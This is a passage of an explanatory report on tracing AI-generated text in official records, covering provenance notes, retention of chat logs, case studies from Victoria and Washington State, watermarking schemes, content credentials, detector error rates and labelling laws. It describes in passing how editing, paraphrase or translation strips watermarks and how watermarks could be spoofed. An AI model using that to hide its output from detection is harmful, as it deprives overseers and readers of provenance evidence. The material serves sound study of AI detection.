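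Version history is better at showing how a passage changed. In the Ropery report, it might preserve the sentence as it was before the grammar add-in made the two assaults the reason for the licence review. It would probably attribute that change to the officer, because she accepted it while using her own account. Finding these versions requires the original file, since a PDF of the finished report does not include them.

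Links can also contain evidence of AI use. ChatGPT has added a tag with its name to the addresses of pages it cites, and a writer who pastes such a link into a footnote may leave the tag there. The tag is good evidence that the link came from ChatGPT, but the writer may have read the page and written the sentence herself, or a colleague may have sent her the link. Google sometimes adds code that makes the browser jump to a particular passage. This is weaker evidence of AI use, because Google also adds the code for featured snippets and people can create such links themselves. The absence of a tag doesn't rule out AI use, because anyone can delete one.

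### A provenance entry for one sentence

The officer could have avoided most of these problems by making a short note when she copied the sentence. The table shows a minimal provenance entry, with an invented date and time, and what someone could reconstruct without it.

| Field | Entry for the Ropery sentence | Could someone recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Source or tool | Google AI Overview, with links to a local newspaper and the council's website | Partly: browser history may show a Google search, but not an Overview |
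| Query | "has the Ropery nightclub had any violent incidents" | Yes, while the full browser history lasts |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 10:40 | Yes, from browser history, or roughly from document versions |
| User | The licensing officer | Usually, from the account she used |
| Original output | "The Ropery had two serious assaults in 2023, and police asked for a review of its licence." | The pasted sentence, if Word saved a version before the edit; the full Overview, only if she kept a copy |
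| Later edits | A grammar add-in changed the second half to say that the assaults "led police to seek a review"; the officer accepted | The new wording, from document versions; the add-in's role, probably not |
| Checker | Nobody | Only from people's memories |

If the officer had used Copilot through her council account, the audit log could show the tool, time and user, and the hidden mailbox folder could contain the query and output until the council deleted them. Neither would show whether she compared the sentence with the newspaper article, though software can log that she opened the article.

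The last row is also the most likely to prevent the error. An officer who has to write "nobody" might decide to read the article first. If she leaves "nobody" there, the solicitor who wants to quote the sentence will know to check it. The entry should also include a copy of the whole Overview, because the officer may have used other parts of it elsewhere.

### The child protection report in Victoria

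In a case from the Australian state of Victoria, investigators had logs of website visits but no prompts or answers. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, concerned a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child. About a week after the worker submitted the report, a lawyer at the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing noticed its unusual language and poor risk assessment. The court report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later cited the doll as one of the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care.

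The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied giving it personal information. The department could not check this because its logs recorded only visits to the ChatGPT website, so OVIC relied on circumstantial evidence. Names appeared frequently in the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT. The worker had used ChatGPT to save time, so it seemed unlikely that they had removed every identifying detail beforehand and put it all back afterwards. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had entered clients' names when demonstrating the tool. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names in this case too.

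The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. It found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, including American spelling and overly positive descriptions of families. Because the unit also had problems with the quality of its casework, reviewers often could not tell whether ChatGPT or poor practice had caused a bad passage, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. Saved prompts could have shown whether ChatGPT was the source in many of these cases.

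The department's website logs were broader but less detailed. They showed that between July and December 2023, nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of a workforce of about 7,000, visited ChatGPT on a departmental device. Some may only have looked at the site or used it for private purposes, and other employees may have used ChatGPT only on their own phones, which the logs didn't cover. In April 2024, the department's chief information officer emailed the employees who had visited the site to ask how they used generative AI at work. Only ten replied, which suggests that an institution can't expect a staff survey to make up for missing logs.

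OVIC ordered the department to block 15 tools, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Grammarly, for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. The list did not include AI features in common search engines. A worker could therefore have followed the ban and still copied an AI Overview into a court report, leaving only a visit to Google in the department's logs.

After the investigation, the department wrongly claimed in its formal response that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for "sensitive work matters". OVIC pointed out that it had found staff doing this.

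### City officials' chat histories in Washington State

Nate Sanford, who works for the Washington State public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, obtained records of ChatGPT conversations, which the Victorian investigators lacked. He used public records law to request two years of conversations from nearly a dozen cities. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports that the requests produced thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully.

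Sanford compared ChatGPT's answers in the conversations with finished documents. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had sent a letter supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. About half of the letter's sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, had sent a member of Congress a letter written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt. She couldn't remember whether her staff had told her that ChatGPT wrote it. None of the records Sanford reviewed disclosed AI use, although Everett's IT department had told staff in July 2024 to label AI text that the city released for policy decisions.

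In some cases, the comparison showed that people had done most of the work. ChatGPT drafted a speech for Everett's mayor, but a video shows that the speech she gave was only vaguely similar. Good logs can therefore help an institution defend its work as well as investigate it. The histories also contain evidence that staff checked ChatGPT's output. When it reported that 29 public comments on Everett's development plan showed concern about rapid growth, an employee replied that the comments seemed to support more housing. The city council later approved updates to the plan that included long passages from ChatGPT, and the published documents do not appear to contain factual errors.

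The cities released no conversations from elected officials. Lund had used the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, but she said the services hadn't saved her chats because she wasn't logged in. She considered the work "transitory" and told Sanford that she now makes sure to log in. Some employees' conversations end with "How do I export my ChatGPT history?", probably because the city had just told them about the request. This suggests that the cities relied at least partly on employees to hand over their own chats, which makes it hard to know whether the release was complete.

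Seattle's AI policy requires approved tools to let the city retrieve and export all prompts and outputs, as quoted in guidance from MRSC, an advisory organisation for Washington's local governments. The city can therefore collect conversations itself, as long as staff use the approved tools.

### How archives treat prompts and answers

National archives define records differently, but they do not expect agencies to keep every AI conversation. In the US, generated text becomes a federal record only if an agency uses it in certain ways. The National Archives and Records Administration applies the same reasoning to logs. A log of everything staff do in an AI system is not automatically a federal record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it for an investigation. The duty to preserve a log may therefore begin only after an investigation has started, by which time the software may have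 deleted it.

The National Archives of Australia, which updated its advice in September 2026, treats all AI-generated content that agencies create or receive as government records. Agencies may destroy most of this content once they no longer need it, but they should keep an output if it contributes substantially to an important record, if they rely on it for a decision, or if it becomes the final record with little human input. They may then also need to keep the prompt to show how the output was generated.

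The difference could matter for a report like the one on the Ropery. Under the US rules, an agency may be able to destroy the summary as an intermediary record. The Australian advice gives more reason to keep a summary that supports a licensing decision, because someone may later challenge the decision. It also recommends labelling text that an agency accepts without review. For example, an agency that files an automatic meeting transcript unchecked should state in the title or notes that AI generated it and that nobody has confirmed the content.

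In the UK, the clearest instructions about prompts come from the information regulator, the ICO, rather than the National Archives. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* tells public authorities that freedom-of-information law covers the AI-generated information they hold, along with the prompts. If a tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool, and it should also move official information from the tool to its own records system. Prompts were already open to requests before the ICO published this guidance in May 2026, since the guidance created no new requirements, as an ICO manager stressed in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026).

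A UK minister similarly told Parliament in a written answer in May 2025 that departments' existing records-management duties apply when they use AI for government business (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, 2025). The general code on those duties, DCMS's *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021), predates ChatGPT.

These rules cover ordinary office work, but specific documents may need more. For example, some laws require police to keep the first draft of an AI-written report.

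### The privacy case against keeping everything

The Washington conversations show why an institution might not want to keep every prompt. Along with drafts of letters and policies, they contained requests for help with declining a birthday invitation, applying for other jobs and managing an employee with ADHD. A colleague's question put that employee's health information in a file that reporters could request, even though the employee had not typed anything into ChatGPT. The cities redacted some confidential material, but redaction takes staff time and depends on someone noticing what needs to be removed.

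Prompts can also contain information about members of the public. If the Victorian department had been able to save the worker's conversation, it could have established whether the worker entered names, but it would also have held another copy of highly sensitive information about a child, in a log that IT staff might be able to read. OVIC objected both to the inaccurate information in the court report and to the disclosure of personal details to OpenAI, which a log would have helped to investigate but could not have reversed.

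The National Archives of Australia also objects that keeping large stores of old conversations costs money, makes important records harder to find and slows responses to freedom-of-information requests. It warns that some AI assistants keep conversations permanently unless an administrator changes the settings. Staff who know their employer keeps every prompt may also switch to personal accounts, which would leave the institution with less evidence than before.

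According to the ICO's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the ICO deletes its staff's Copilot prompts and responses after only seven days, and Teams recordings and transcripts after 21. This limits how much personal information it holds, but people rarely ask about a document within a week of its being written. Under a seven-day rule, West Midlands would have deleted the Copilot exchange by 12 September 2025, almost three months before MPs first asked Guildford about AI.

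The Copilot result in West Midlands survived because the intelligence manager had emailed it to a commander. An institution can preserve such records deliberately by requiring staff to save any generated text they rely on, with its prompt, in the relevant case file. It can then delete the remaining conversations fairly quickly. This is close to what the ICO and the Australian archives recommend, and it protects privacy much better than logging everything permanently.

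However, it works only if staff recognise generated text when they use it. The licensing officer would not save an Overview she had mistaken for a newspaper quotation. Training may help, as may a rule asking staff to save the source of every factual claim they copy, whether or not they think AI wrote it.

The Australian archives advise agencies to make sure they can suspend automatic deletion when an inquiry, a court case or an information request begins. For West Midlands Police, the hearing on 1 December 2025 would have been an obvious time to do so. Under Microsoft's default settings, the audit record of the search would not have been deleted for about another three months.

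## Watermarks, attached metadata and text detectors

If no log of a search or chatbot conversation survives, an investigator can still examine the document. Its wording may contain a watermark, and files made with AI may carry signed metadata. A detector can also estimate from the style whether AI wrote a passage. Detecting a watermark or judging style requires a fairly long passage with little editing, but generated text often enters a record as an edited sentence or two.

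### How a text watermark works

At many points in a sentence, a language model could use any of several words, and it picks one at random. Watermarking software makes this choice depend on a secret key. Readers can't see any difference, but a detector with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern the key produces. The pattern is in the words, so it remains when someone copies and pastes them.

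Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described the green-list method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the software takes these steps:

1. It combines the previous token with the key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to divide the model's vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random, but the same number always produces the same lists.
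3. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.
4. It picks the next token at random, using the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose a model has written "police asked for a" and gives "review" and "hearing" a 50% chance each of coming next. If only "review" is green, a bonus of 2 raises its probability to 88%. After a different word, "hearing" might be green instead, so the software does not favour either word throughout the text.

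The bonus has little effect when one word is clearly right. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", so the model might give it a probability of 99.9%. If "Obama" is red, the bonus for the alternatives lowers that only to about 99.3%. This keeps the watermark from forcing odd words into a sentence, but it also leaves very little of the watermark in predictable text.

To test a document, a detector recreates the lists at every point and counts the green tokens. It does not need access to the language model. It then calculates a score:

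*z* = (*s* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

- *T* is the number of tokens in the text.
- *s* is the number of those tokens that are green.
- *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the software puts on the green list each time.
- *z* is the distance between the green count and the count expected by chance, in standard deviations.

Someone writing without the key will use about *γT* green tokens by chance, so the top of the formula is the surplus over that number. The bottom is the standard deviation, or how much the count normally varies. In the table, half of the vocabulary is green (*γ* = 0.5). The watermarked text contains 70% green tokens, and the remaining text contains the expected 50%.

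| Text | *T* | *s* | Green tokens expected by chance | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watermarked tokens | 20 | 14 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 200 watermarked tokens | 200 | 140 | 100 | 5.7 |
| 20 watermarked tokens among 480 unmarked ones | 500 | 254 | 250 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the surplus is 4 and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, so *z* is about 1.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked only if *z* is above 4, a score that about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would reach. If 70% of its tokens are green, a passage needs more than 100 tokens to pass that threshold.

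The sentence that the licensing officer copied from the Overview about the Ropery has 17 words, or roughly 20 tokens. Even if it had a watermark, it would resemble the first row of the table. That would be weak evidence, because about one in 17 unmarked passages of that length would contain 14 or more green tokens by chance. Once the sentence was in a 500-token report, a test of the whole report would show almost no sign of the watermark.

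An investigator could test short stretches separately, but some would look watermarked by chance. A 500-token report contains 481 overlapping stretches of 20 tokens. If a person wrote all of it, about 28 of those stretches would still contain at least 14 green tokens. The test is much more useful if the investigator already suspects a particular passage.

A stronger watermark can work on shorter text. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a person would have used about nine green tokens in a 36-token passage, while the model used 28. But a stronger watermark also interferes more with word choice, which can make the writing worse.

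Kirchenbauer and colleagues also used the model OPT-1.3B to generate about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, starting from the openings of news articles. The detector identified 98.4% of them. When the researchers set aside the most predictable quarter of the passages, it identified all the rest. In most of the passages it missed, the model had reproduced, or nearly reproduced, text that a person had written.

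Repetition can cause a false alarm. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a biography that uses the full name 50 times gains 50 green tokens from one coincidence. Official documents also repeat names and stock phrases, such as "safety advisory group". Counting each repeated phrase only once corrects for this. Researchers still use the basic test, and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) applies the same formula.

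### Google's SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, is the watermark with the most extensive published tests. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software runs a small knockout tournament among words the model might have used anyway, instead of giving some words a bonus.

In a three-round version, the model draws eight candidates for the next token, and a likely token may be drawn more than once. The software combines the key with the previous four tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, it pairs the candidates at random and keeps the higher scorer from each pair, breaking ties at random. Four candidates remain after the first round and two after the second, and the winner of the third becomes the next token.

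The detector recalculates these scores for a finished text and takes the average:

Score = (1 / *mT*) × the sum of all *g* values

Here *m* is the number of rounds, *T* is the number of tokens, and each *g* value is the score of one token in one round. The average score is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text, whose tokens were chosen in tournaments won by those with higher scores. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments.

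The scores don't depend on a word's meaning, so when each match has two candidates, every word is as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark, averaged over all the random numbers the software might use. The green-list method changes those probabilities more.

Google tested whether watermarking affected the quality of responses from its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random share of users' questions to a watermarked version and an equal share to an unmarked one, then compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and did not prefer either.

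These tests show that the watermark does not noticeably harm the writing. Dathathri and colleagues separately measured how reliably a detector finds it, using smaller public models, including Google's Gemma. SynthID-Text outperformed the best existing methods on text of the same length. The researchers also let the detector return no result when the score was unclear. Among the remaining texts, it could identify 95% of the watermarked ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

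Results for current products could be worse, because larger and more advanced models tend to put more probability on the most likely next word, which leaves the tournament fewer plausible alternatives.

### Which search and office products mark text

A detector can find a watermark only if the product added one. EU law has required providers to mark generated text since August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the relevant part of a voluntary code on how to mark text. Their products still differ considerably.

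Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarking for the Gemini app and website in May 2024. It is less clear which other Google products use it. In 2026, a developer asked on Google's forum whether text that programs request directly from Gemini carries a watermark (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*). The first reply said no, but a later one apologised and said that it does. A council's IT department could easily make the same mistake as the people answering for Google.

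Google's *Responsibility & Safety* says the company embeds SynthID across its "generative AI consumer products". That could include the text of AI Overviews and the text Gemini writes in Docs or Gmail, but the phrase is too general to establish that either carries a watermark.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has made the clearest commitment to watermarking text. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that watermark text, including the company's newest, Claude Fable 5.2, and several released before August 2026. The watermark also applies when customers use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

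Microsoft documents no watermark for text in its office products. However, *Claude Watermarks*, an answer on its community forum, points out that Copilot can pass a request to Claude if the organisation allows it. Copilot's response might then contain Anthropic's watermark, although Microsoft does not document this. The forum answer advises users who need to know which model wrote something to choose Claude explicitly and keep the conversation. It also advises against treating copied text "as carrying a detectable signature".

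OpenAI's *EU AI Act* lists SynthID watermarks for images and audio, but not for text. OpenAI's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* says the company is working to extend its marking to text. OpenAI had abandoned an earlier plan to watermark ChatGPT's answers. According to Search Engine Journal, a company survey had found that almost 30% of users would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its answers.

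Even in late 2026, Copilot and ChatGPT, the tools used in the West Midlands and Victoria cases, had no documented text watermark that an investigator could check for.

### What a watermark can miss

Text can lose its watermark in ordinary office work. Anthropic says heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation may leave no detectable mark, and that a very short passage may never have had one. The EU code asks companies to watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and a typical copied sentence is much shorter.

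A model also has little choice of words when it states facts. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is correct. A list of names, dates and addresses may therefore contain almost no evidence of its origin, even though these are often the details investigators most want to trace.

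A watermark in a long text can survive some editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if someone changed 200 tokens in a strongly watermarked text of 1,000, the score would still be about 6.3, even if every change did as much damage as possible. A watermark in the single Ropery sentence would be much easier to lose. If the Overview had carried a SynthID watermark that depended on the previous four tokens, as in the published tests, only one word, "licence", would still follow the same four words after the grammar add-in rewrote the sentence.

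Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text written by a person may carry a detectable watermark even if Claude only proofread or translated it. Anthropic also says a light proofread might leave too little to detect. Both can be true because the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects ten commas in an officer's report, nearly all the words are still the officer's. If it translates the report from Polish, Claude chooses every English word, even though the officer decided what to say.

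A detected watermark therefore shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it does not identify the user, the employer or the conversation. An institution would still need a log or a witness to find out who used Claude and what they asked. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* takes a similarly narrow view of what these marks show.

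People may also be able to forge a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list "spoofing", making text appear to come from a model that did not write it, among the attacks researchers are still studying. A person accused because of a watermark could therefore argue that someone else planted it.

### Who can check a watermark

Most institutions can't check a text for a watermark themselves. In late 2026, Anthropic offered its watermark detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, independent researchers and some businesses with their own legal duties. According to Google's forum replies, no public tool can check text from its hosted Gemini models. Google has published a SynthID detector for developers who run their own models and hold their own keys, but the detector cannot read Google's watermark.

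An investigator who doesn't know which tool someone used would have to approach several companies. Anthropic's detector can identify only Claude's text, so a negative result doesn't rule out Gemini or ChatGPT. This may improve, because companies must make their detection systems work together by February 2027, according to PPC Land.

Companies have a reason to restrict access, because a watermark is harder to imitate when its key is secret. But an institution that relies on a company's verdict can't repeat the test or examine how it works. It should at least ask for the score, the length of the passage and the false positive rate at the chosen threshold.

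A company could instead store every answer its model gives and search the archive for matches. Dathathri and colleagues note that this raises privacy concerns, because the company would have to keep all its users' conversations.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed metadata, attached to a file, that record how the file was made. They follow an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The company that makes a file signs this record cryptographically, so software can check who signed it and whether anyone has since altered the signed content. Unlike with a watermark, any program that supports the standard can read the record without a secret key.

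When Claude creates an image in a supported format, Anthropic attaches a credential identifying the file as made or processed by Claude. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the same credential standard. OpenAI has introduced a public tool that checks uploaded images for OpenAI credentials and SynthID watermarks.

The credential is attached to the file, so copying only the words or pictures a reader sees leaves it behind. Suppose the licensing officer asks Claude to draw a chart of incidents near the Ropery and saves it as a PNG image. A colleague with the original file can read the credential. If the officer pastes a screenshot of the chart into her report, the screenshot is a new image without the credential. Ordinary conversion or re-saving can also remove it, and OpenAI warns that metadata may disappear when people upload, download or share a file.

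Copying text has the same effect. When someone copies a sentence from one document into another, the characters and perhaps the formatting carry over, but the original file's metadata does not. The new report has its own metadata, which might accurately name the officer as the author and give the afternoon she created it, but would not show where the sentence came from.

An intact credential can also mislead readers. If the officer kept the original chart in her report, the credential would show that Claude had processed the image, but not whether AI had written any of the surrounding text. Institutions should therefore keep the original files of images and charts they rely on, and look for other evidence about the text.

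### How detectors judge text

A text detector compares a document's wording with patterns in human and AI writing, so it doesn't need a watermark key or metadata. Developers usually train it on many examples of both. Anthropic mentions two habits in AI text that such software can pick up: frequent use of the word "quietly", and sentences that reject one description to offer another. People write like this too, so a detector has to combine many weak clues into an estimate.

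A text detector's accuracy depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. A developer can usually improve one rate by changing the detector's threshold, but this makes the other worse. Both rates also depend on the kind of text being tested. Dathathri and colleagues warn that detectors perform poorly on kinds of writing they were not trained on, and that they need constant retraining as the differences between human and AI text shrink.

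The two largest studies discussed here used Pangram, a commercial detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), reports that Pangram wrongly flagged about 0.001% of human-written news articles in the company's own test. A separate evaluation found a higher rate of 0.08%, which is still less than one text in a thousand.

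These rates may not apply to a sentence in a council report. In a later study of political campaigns, the researchers excluded passages under 70 tokens because Pangram requires at least that many. They note that Pangram works best on complete sentences totalling more than 100 words, from types of writing common online. Minutes, police logs and witness statements may not meet these conditions.

### AI text in American newspapers

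Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles for suspected AI text. It labelled 5.2% of all the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning that some parts appeared to be written by humans and others by AI.

The rate was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It also varied by subject, from 4.3% for articles on conflict and war to 27.7% for weather reports. Opinion pieces in a separate collection from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were about six times as likely as news articles from the same papers to contain suspected AI text (4.5% against 0.7%). Politicians, company directors and other guests wrote many of the flagged pieces.

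The researchers read 200 articles flagged by Pangram and found that only seven disclosed AI use. They found no public AI policy on the websites of 186 of the newspapers that published the articles, and two others banned AI-written articles. Pangram's label alone can't establish whether someone at those two newspapers broke the rules, and a wrong label could have led to an unfair accusation against a journalist who followed them.

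Several of the researchers list Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, as an affiliation, so they had an interest in its performing well. The researchers compared it with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 1,000 articles. The two agreed on 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labeled human-written but only 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think most of the disagreement came from how the two products treat text that mixes human and AI writing.

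The overall finding is fairly secure. At a false positive rate of 0.08%, only about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. Even if Pangram was wrong every time it disagreed with GPTZero, and the same proportion applied to the full collection, about 7% of articles would still contain AI text. Individual articles are much harder to judge with confidence, and the researchers "do not assert definitive authorship attributions" for any of them.

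In a rare test of how translation affects detection, they used a language model to translate 300 articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram again. The verdict stayed the same for 83.2% of the translations overall, but for only 74.7% of the Vietnamese ones. Translation was far more likely to hide suspected AI text than to make human text look AI-generated. Investigators should therefore test the surviving version closest to the original.

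### AI text in political campaigns

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, studied 12,977 candidates in American federal, state and local elections from 2023 to 2025. They collected text and images from the campaign websites, emails and X posts they could find. The detector Pangram flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples as AI-generated or mixed. The rate was 7.5% for websites, 8.2% for posts and 3.7% for emails.

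Campaigns disclosed AI use even less often than newspapers did. The researchers searched the website text for phrases that acknowledge AI use and read the results. They found one disclosure, which said that the site contained "content created with artificial intelligence" but didn't identify which content. They also examined 505 posts on X with images that another AI model had flagged, and found no disclosures. Most state election laws on AI cover only deceptive material, so many of these campaigns may have had no legal duty to disclose their AI use.

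Campaign finance reports offered a way to compare the detector with outside evidence. The researchers identified 129 candidates who had reported spending money on AI tools and whose material they had collected. Only 54% of these candidates had even one flagged text or image. (Elsewhere, the paper says that 48% had none, which would make the figure 52%.)

Gueorguieva and colleagues give several possible reasons for the mismatch between spending and detection:

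- The detection tools have limits and may miss some AI text.
- Some AI products do not create text or images. Many of the 129 candidates paid for software that helps campaigns contact voters or make fundraising calls.
- Campaigns may use free AI services, which do not appear in spending reports.
- Campaigns may not list what they bought item by item.

The last two reasons explain why a campaign might publish AI text without reporting any spending on AI, but not why nearly half of the campaigns that did report spending had nothing flagged. Detection errors and AI tools with other purposes are better explanations for that group. Some AI content may also have been outside the sample, because the researchers could not recover all the material from past campaigns and did not examine videos.

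The 54% figure does not measure the detector's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the 129 candidates published AI text. But the comparison shows why a clean result is weak evidence that someone never used AI. Sixteen candidates paid for Grammarly, for example, and the researchers acknowledge that detectors may miss AI used only for editing.

They disclose in their own paper that they used Claude to help write code and to improve grammar and clarity. Readers could not have learned from a detector which tool they used or for which tasks.

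### Why many flags can be wrong

A detector can be right about most documents and still be wrong about many of those it flags. Suppose an institution tests 1,000 documents, of which 50 (5%) contain AI text. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 45 of those 50. The number of false flags depends on its false positive rate for the other 950.

| | 1% false positive rate | 5% false positive rate |
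|---|---|---|
| Documents with AI text that it flags | 45 | 45 |
| Documents without AI text that it flags | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| All flagged documents | 54.5 | 92.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 49% |

With a 5% false positive rate, the detector judges 95% of the human documents correctly, but more than half of its flags are wrong. The human documents greatly outnumber the AI documents, so even though the detector catches most of the AI documents, it flags more human ones.

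The general formula is:

Share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of documents that contain AI text, *d* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate. If 1% of the documents contained AI text, a 1% false positive rate would make slightly more than half of the flags wrong. With the 0.08% rate from the separate evaluation of Pangram, about 98% of the flags in the original example would be right. An institution can count on this large improvement only if the detector performs as well on the institution's documents as it did in the evaluation.

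Other evidence can change the calculation. Suppose an auditor selects documents because they cite sources that don't exist, and half of them contain AI text. With the same 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, about 99% of the flags would be right. But a clean result would be less reassuring, because about one in 11 of the documents the detector cleared would contain AI text.

Testing each paragraph of a report separately increases the risk of a false alarm. If each human-written paragraph has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a report with 40 such paragraphs has a 33% chance of at least one. An official told only that software "found AI" in her report should ask how many passages it tested.

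### What a flag can justify

A flag is a good reason to look for better evidence. An investigator can check the facts in the passage, look at earlier versions of the document and ask the writer where the wording came from. Checking the facts may be especially useful, since Russell and colleagues found that articles labelled AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain hallucinated claims as those labelled human. Even if the flag is wrong, checking is worthwhile because readers need the passage to be accurate.

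A detector's flag is not enough evidence to discipline someone or to tell a court that AI wrote a document. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, an employer who punished the writer of every flagged document would punish more innocent people than AI users. The accused would also have trouble defending themselves, because they could not inspect the reasons for the score and few people keep notes and drafts that prove they wrote a paragraph.

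An average error rate can hide unfairness to a particular group. Dathathri and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Suppose such writers produced 50 of the 950 human documents in the example, and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of theirs but only 0.5% of the others. That would be 5 false flags for non-native speakers and 4.5 for everyone else. The overall rate would still be 1%, but more than half of the false flags would fall on the people who wrote about 5% of the human documents.

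Even a correct result can lead to a false accusation. An officer who writes her report in Polish and has Claude translate it may produce English text with a strong watermark. If her manager concludes that AI invented the contents, he has misunderstood what the test measures. He should ask for her Polish draft before he decides anything, because it would be better evidence of where the contents came from than the result of a second detector.

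A clean result does not justify denying AI use either. If West Midlands Police had run their report through a detector before the hearing in January 2026, the sentence about West Ham would probably have been too short to test on its own, and the surrounding text could have hidden it. A chief constable who then told MPs that the software had found no AI would have described the test accurately but still given them the wrong idea about the match.

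## Laws that require generated text to be labelled

AI companies are adding watermarks to text partly because some laws now require it. Most labelling laws apply to the companies that supply AI tools, and a few also apply to the people or organisations that publish the output.

| Law | Who has a duty | Does it cover text? | What triggers the duty | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
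| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that supply generative AI | Yes | The system generates or alters content | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations that use AI | Yes | They publish AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | The same | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, online platforms and people who post AI content | Yes | Generating content or posting it online | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
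| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer AI products | Yes | Offering a product based on generative AI | 30 million won | 22 January 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Companies whose generative AI has over a million monthly users | No | The system generates images, video or audio | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026 |

None of these laws would have ensured that the councillors knew a search engine wrote a sentence in the Ropery report. The EU's rules come closest, and they are also the clearest example of the limits of the duty to label.

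### The two duties in Article 50

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out Article 50 as EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026. Two of the article's duties concern generated text.

The first duty applies to "providers", the companies that supply an AI system under their own name. They must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format, for example with a watermark, so that software can detect it. The duty does not apply to the extent that the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input.

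The second applies to "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. If they publish AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they must tell readers that AI generated or altered it. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Article 50 also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. This informs the person using the chatbot, but not someone who later reads its text in a report.

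The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are one of two documents that explain how to comply with Article 50. They interpret the law but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines in draft on 20 July and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its webpage, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

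The other document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies and public bodies can choose to sign. Signing makes it easier to show compliance but does not prove it conclusively. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 103 of them for the part on marking and 219 for the part on labelling. The few public bodies that had signed the part on labelling included Barcelona Provincial Council and the European Court of Auditors.

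### Which dates apply

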